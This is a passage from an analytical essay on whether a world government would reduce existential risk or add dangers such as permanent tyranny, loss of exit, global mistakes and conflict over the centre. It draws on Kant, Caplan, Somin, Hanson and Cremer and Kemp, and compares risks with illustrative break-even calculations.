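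The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that political unity would reduce the risk enough. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so on his reasoning a world government would have only about 20 times as much incentive to prevent extinction as the United States has. Jebari and Adler answer that most of the benefit would come from ending rivalry between states. Their answer is good for nuclear war and AI races, but weaker for an individual who wants to release a pathogen.

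The theories also agree less than they seem to. Wendt expects a world state, Deudney thinks one is possible but not inevitable, and liberal theorists expect a union of states linked by trade and institutions. Jebari and Adler suggest that such a system could emerge within centuries, citing the growth of trade from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But nearly all of that growth came before 2008. Because a union of sovereign states would meet their definition, their argument supports strong cooperation under binding rules at least as much as it supports a world state.

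## The dangers of a world government

A world government could end war between states and still be worse than what it replaced. Some critics expect it to be too strong, others too weak. Immanuel Kant expected both. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a single power over the whole earth would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy.

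Kant did not spell out the mechanism, but a plausible one is that officials in a distant capital know little about local conditions and inspire little loyalty, so they have to rely on force. Rule by force then destroys the habits of self-government that could have held society together once the government could no longer impose order.

Kant objected to a universal monarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ultimate ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens, though he thought it unattainable in the conditions of his time. The 20th-century philosopher John Rawls extended Kant's objection to any world government with the usual powers of a state, which he thought would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

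Size alone is no longer a good reason to expect despotism. India has more people than the whole world had in 1795, and it has held competitive elections for most of its history since independence. The stronger modern arguments are about what a government without neighbours would lack.

### Rival states and the end of totalitarian rule

A totalitarian government tries to control almost every part of life, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mainly suppresses opposition. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the totalitarian governments of the 20th century did not last longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, but foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions starved under them. Their successors changed the system. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers,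 Deng Xiaoping returned farming to private hands in practice, and Gorbachev began reforms he could not control.

Caplan thinks these successors softened largely because richer and freer countries existed, and senior officials were the people most likely to see them. Deng, for example, toured Japan and Singapore in late 1978, just before China's reforms began. A government can shut out such influences, but then it falls behind. Japan's shoguns, who were not totalitarian, restricted foreign contact for over two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, the shoguns could not match them, and their government fell 15 years later.

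A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to envy, and it could stagnate without risking conquest. Technology might also solve the problem of succession. Caplan worries less about surveillance of the public than about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep secret doubters out of the ruling party, or medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

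He estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

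Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, and they rest on very few cases. He treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically a single data point. The 250-fold gap between 0.1% and 25% is also less informative than it looks, because a world government can hardly exist if the number of countries has not fallen.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If a united world has a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism and the overall chance is 5%, the chance of unification can be at most 5/25, or 20%. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If he gave that a 60% chance, his overall estimate would have to be at least 15%.

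Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin as a democracy, and that the danger is that it later becomes totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. He doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, because rivals would catch up too soon. Forethought's work on AGI gives reasons to be less confident that they would.

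A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib (2005) offered another reply, that a would-be despot needs a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers and would not have one under a world government. This reply has some merit, but despots can also find enemies at home.

### Losing the option to leave

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that a world government would take away people's ability to "vote with their feet" by moving to a country whose laws they prefer. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. People choosing a country to live in have a good reason to study them, because their choice decides which laws they live under. Voters under a world government would have to follow the affairs of the whole planet, and each would have even less chance of affecting the result.

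Leaving also puts pressure on governments. Around three million people fled East Germany before 1961, and the losses forced its rulers either to govern better or to stop people from leaving. They built the Berlin Wall. Exit protects people only if their government lets them go and another lets them in. Somin accepts that a world government might make migration between regions easier, but that would help people escape only a bad regional government, not a bad central one.

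The risk of tyranny also accumulates. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and gives the risk over a century as 37%. That figure is the chance of avoiding dictatorship (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the risk would be 63%. A dictatorship need not be permanent, and many countries have recovered from one, often with help or pressure from abroad.

Somin adds that if a world government were set up in the next few decades, most of the people it governed would have little or no experience of stable democracy. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, found that about 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024.

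### Decay and mistakes that reach everyone

A world government might decay even if no one seized power. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson contrasts systems that keep improving with systems that decay. Large computer programs become harder to change as their parts grow more entangled, until someone writes a replacement from scratch. Older companies tend to grow more slowly, but an industry with many companies keeps innovating because new ones displace the old. Hanson leaves open which of these a world government would resemble. It seems closer to a single ageing company, since no competitor could displace it.

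Decay might at least end a tyranny, so the chances of permanent tyranny and of collapse should not both be high. But a collapse could happen everywhere at once, with no unaffected country to help rebuild.

In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a competent world government. He thinks any familiar kind would be too incompetent to last long, but a more effective kind might last, and would then pursue whatever goals its founders had given it. If those goals were to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank towards extinction.

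Even a well-meaning government makes mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed mainstream genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, and geneticists there could not work freely again until the mid-1960s. Soviet scientists could later learn from biologists in other countries, who had continued their research. A world government with the same policy might have stopped that research everywhere.

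Suppose a government has a 10% chance of adopting some disastrous policy. A world government would then have a 10% chance of imposing it on everyone. If ten governments decided independently, the chance that all of them would adopt it is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one would is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Separate governments are far safer when a mistake harms only the people who live under the government that makes it, but far more dangerous when one government's mistake can kill everybody. This is a good argument for common rules on a few technologies and separate governments for everything else.

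### Fighting over the centre

The more a central government controls, the more reason groups have to fight over it. A party that loses power in one country may find refuge or allies in another, but a region that lost all influence over a world government would have nobody outside to appeal to, so it might fight to prevent that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected a world government to serve its own interests as an organisation, and thought that resistance to it could cause endless civil wars.

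A shared army can come to serve one member against others, as Yugoslavia's did. It recruited from every republic, much as Einstein wanted his world force to recruit from every nation. As the federation broke up in 1991, the army increasingly served Serbia's leaders and fought republics that were trying to leave. The Yugoslav wars of the 1990s killed more than 100,000 people.

### What constitutional safeguards can do

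Kant gave the best general argument for safeguards, which is that a well-designed constitution does not need good rulers. He wrote that even "a race of devils" could organise a state, if they were intelligent, by arranging its powers so that each devil's selfishness checked the others'.

| Safeguard | Dangers it reduces most | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Federal division of powers | Mistakes that reach everyone; loss of exit | Crises draw power to the centre |
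| Supermajorities | Seizure of power by a narrow majority | Bad laws become harder to repeal |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers that become permanent | Rulers control the body that renews them |
| Courts | Gradual expansion of powers | Rulers replace judges or ignore them |
| Limited remit | Most of them, including fights over the centre | Superior force can override it |

Thomas Pogge, another philosopher, proposes a federal division in which a world government would have the final word on some subjects and states on others. Regions could then keep trying different policies. But Somin points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially in crises. American federal spending has risen from about 2% of national output before the First World War to over 20% now.

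Requiring a supermajority can make a world dictatorship much less likely. Suppose nine regional blocs share power, and each has a 30% chance of coming under a government that would support a dictatorship. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least five blocs would support one is about 10%, but the probability that at least seven would is only 0.4%. In practice they would not be independent, because fear and political fashions spread across borders. Requiring seven votes also lets three blocs prevent the repeal of a bad law.

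Expiry dates help with that problem, since a law that needs seven votes for renewal lapses unless it keeps broad support. Their historical record is mixed. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes how governments use emergencies to gain powers that then become permanent. It cites the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Congress gave some of the act's surveillance provisions an expiry date, then renewed them for years before several lapsed in 2020. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 the parliament contained only his supporters, and it renewed the act.

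Courts depend on others to obey them. After 2015, Poland's government filled its constitutional court with allies. The European Union's court fined Poland €1 million a day in 2021 over a related dispute about judges, and the EU withheld large sums until voters replaced the government. A world government's court would have no outside body to support it in this way.

A limited remit protects against more dangers than the other safeguards because it leaves most of life outside the government's control. Somin concedes that constitutional limits have often slowed centralisation even where they did not stop it. But all the safeguards become much weaker if the government has the only serious army.

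### Dangers that a minimal authority would share

An authority limited to a few existential risks would leave rival states in place. People could still move to another country, countries could still copy one another's successes, and officials of a cruel government could see a better one elsewhere. But the authority would need inspectors, secrets and a way to enforce its rules, and a government could abuse all of these.

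Governments can use international inspections to spy. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An authority over AI or biology would see commercial secrets as well as military ones, and whoever controlled it could use them to help favoured companies or countries.

Some secrecy would be unavoidable, because publishing the details of a forbidden pathogen could help someone make it. But secrecy would also prevent voters from judging some of what the authority did. Cremer and Kemp argue that the nuclear threat led the United States to build a vast system of official secrecy and to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. They doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A global authority could limit this danger by having inspectors from rival countries work together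 and by publishing everything except the dangerous technical details.

Force is the most dangerous of the three, so an authority that relies on its members for enforcement would be safer than one with its own army. But an authority that controlled the only superintelligent AI could gain superior force without an army.

A shared rule can also spread a mistake. If the global standard for screening DNA orders failed to cover a dangerous sequence, every supplier that followed it might miss that sequence. The treaty should therefore set a minimum and leave countries free to adopt stricter rules.

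Somin warns that strong global institutions might attract less resistance than a declared world government because voters would not recognise the danger. This is a reason to write down the institutions' limits at the start, when states can still refuse to join.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp also object that a small group with unusual values has defined existential risk. They argue that the field's most influential work combines three beliefs: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that more total happiness is always better, and that effects on the far future can matter most. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the second belief. Much of the field's research is done at a few elite universities, and billionaires provide much of its funding.

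The definition of existential catastrophe matters in practice. By one of Bostrom's definitions, humanity would suffer such a catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but stopped advancing technologically. An authority with a legal duty to prevent existential catastrophes might conclude that it had to stop countries from permanently giving up advanced AI.

Ord's definition avoids this by leaving open what humanity's potential is until people have had time to reflect on it. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to that potential without first deciding what it is, but they accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction. Their objection is therefore strong against a general mandate to protect humanity's potential, but much weaker against a treaty on engineered pandemics, which needs no theory of the far future. The objection does not discredit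 the research itself, since specialists often have unusual values, but there is a problem when their judgement binds people who never accepted it.

Cremer and Kemp want diverse groups of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies before governments adopt them. They expect such groups to make fewer errors than a narrow elite and to reject extreme measures. But citizens and their representatives do not always reject such measures in a crisis. For example, the US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1.

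Democratic control of a global authority could also mean several things. If every state had one vote, two-thirds of UN members could outvote the rest while representing less than a tenth of the world's people. If every person had one vote, India and China would have about 35% of the votes, and the Chinese government does not allow free elections. Passing a law could require a majority of both states and people, but many of the delegates would still answer to autocrats.

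An assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot would avoid some of these problems. It would have about 178 members from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States. Organisers tried this on a small scale in 2021 with a global climate assembly of 100 people, which had no power over governments. The larger assembly could reasonably review an authority's budget, emergency measures and requests for new powers. Members from repressive countries would need protection, because they might otherwise vote as their governments wished.

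### How much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting?

The dangers of a world government have to be weighed against those it would reduce. Suppose the present order carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe per century, and a world government would cut this to 2% but add some chance, t, of permanent tyranny. If the two dangers are independent and equally bad, the change lowers the total risk only if

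t < 1 − (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 8.2%.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Risk under the present order | Risk under a world government, without tyranny | Break-even chance of tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% (Ord's estimate) | 2% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.0% |

The break-even chance also depends on how bad permanent tyranny would be. In the 10% and 2% case, it would be about 16% if tyranny were half as bad as extinction, and about 4% if it were twice as bad. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If creating the government carried a 3% risk of a catastrophic war, the break-even chance would fall from 8.2% to 5.3%.

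Caplan's estimate of a 25% chance over 1,000 years works out at about 2.8% per century if the world were united for the whole period, or 5.6% if it were united for half of it. Both are below 8.2%, so his opposition depends on his view of the other dangers as well as on his fear of tyranny. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism growing out of campaigns against global warming and asteroids.

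A minimal set of binding rules changes the comparison. Suppose it would cut the risk of catastrophe to 4% but add a 1% chance of permanent tyranny.

| Option | Catastrophe | Added chance of tyranny | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present order | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| World government, lower risk of tyranny | 2% | 3% | 4.9% |
| World government, higher risk of tyranny | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Minimal set that works well | 4% | 1% | 5.0% |
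| Minimal set that works poorly | 8% | 1% | 8.9% |

A world government would now be the safest option only if its chance of tyranny were below about 3.0%, down from 8.2%. But if the great powers ignored the minimal set of rules, so that it cut the risk of catastrophe only to 8%, that threshold would rise back to 7.1%. The case against world government therefore depends on how well narrower rules would work.

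Countries also have reason to demand more than a slight advantage from a world government before forming one. If they begin with a few strong rules, they can still unite later, but a world government that turned tyrannical might never let them separate. This argument is weaker if a catastrophe is likely while they wait.

Premise 4, that a general world government would add more danger than safety, is unproven if the alternative is the present order, because nobody knows the risk of catastrophe or of permanent tyranny well enough to tell. The premise is probably true if the great powers would otherwise keep the present order and obey a minimal set of binding rules. With those rules in place, a world government's general authority over taxes, trade and schools would prevent few additional catastrophes, and it would remove the rival states that have done most to end or soften totalitarian rule.
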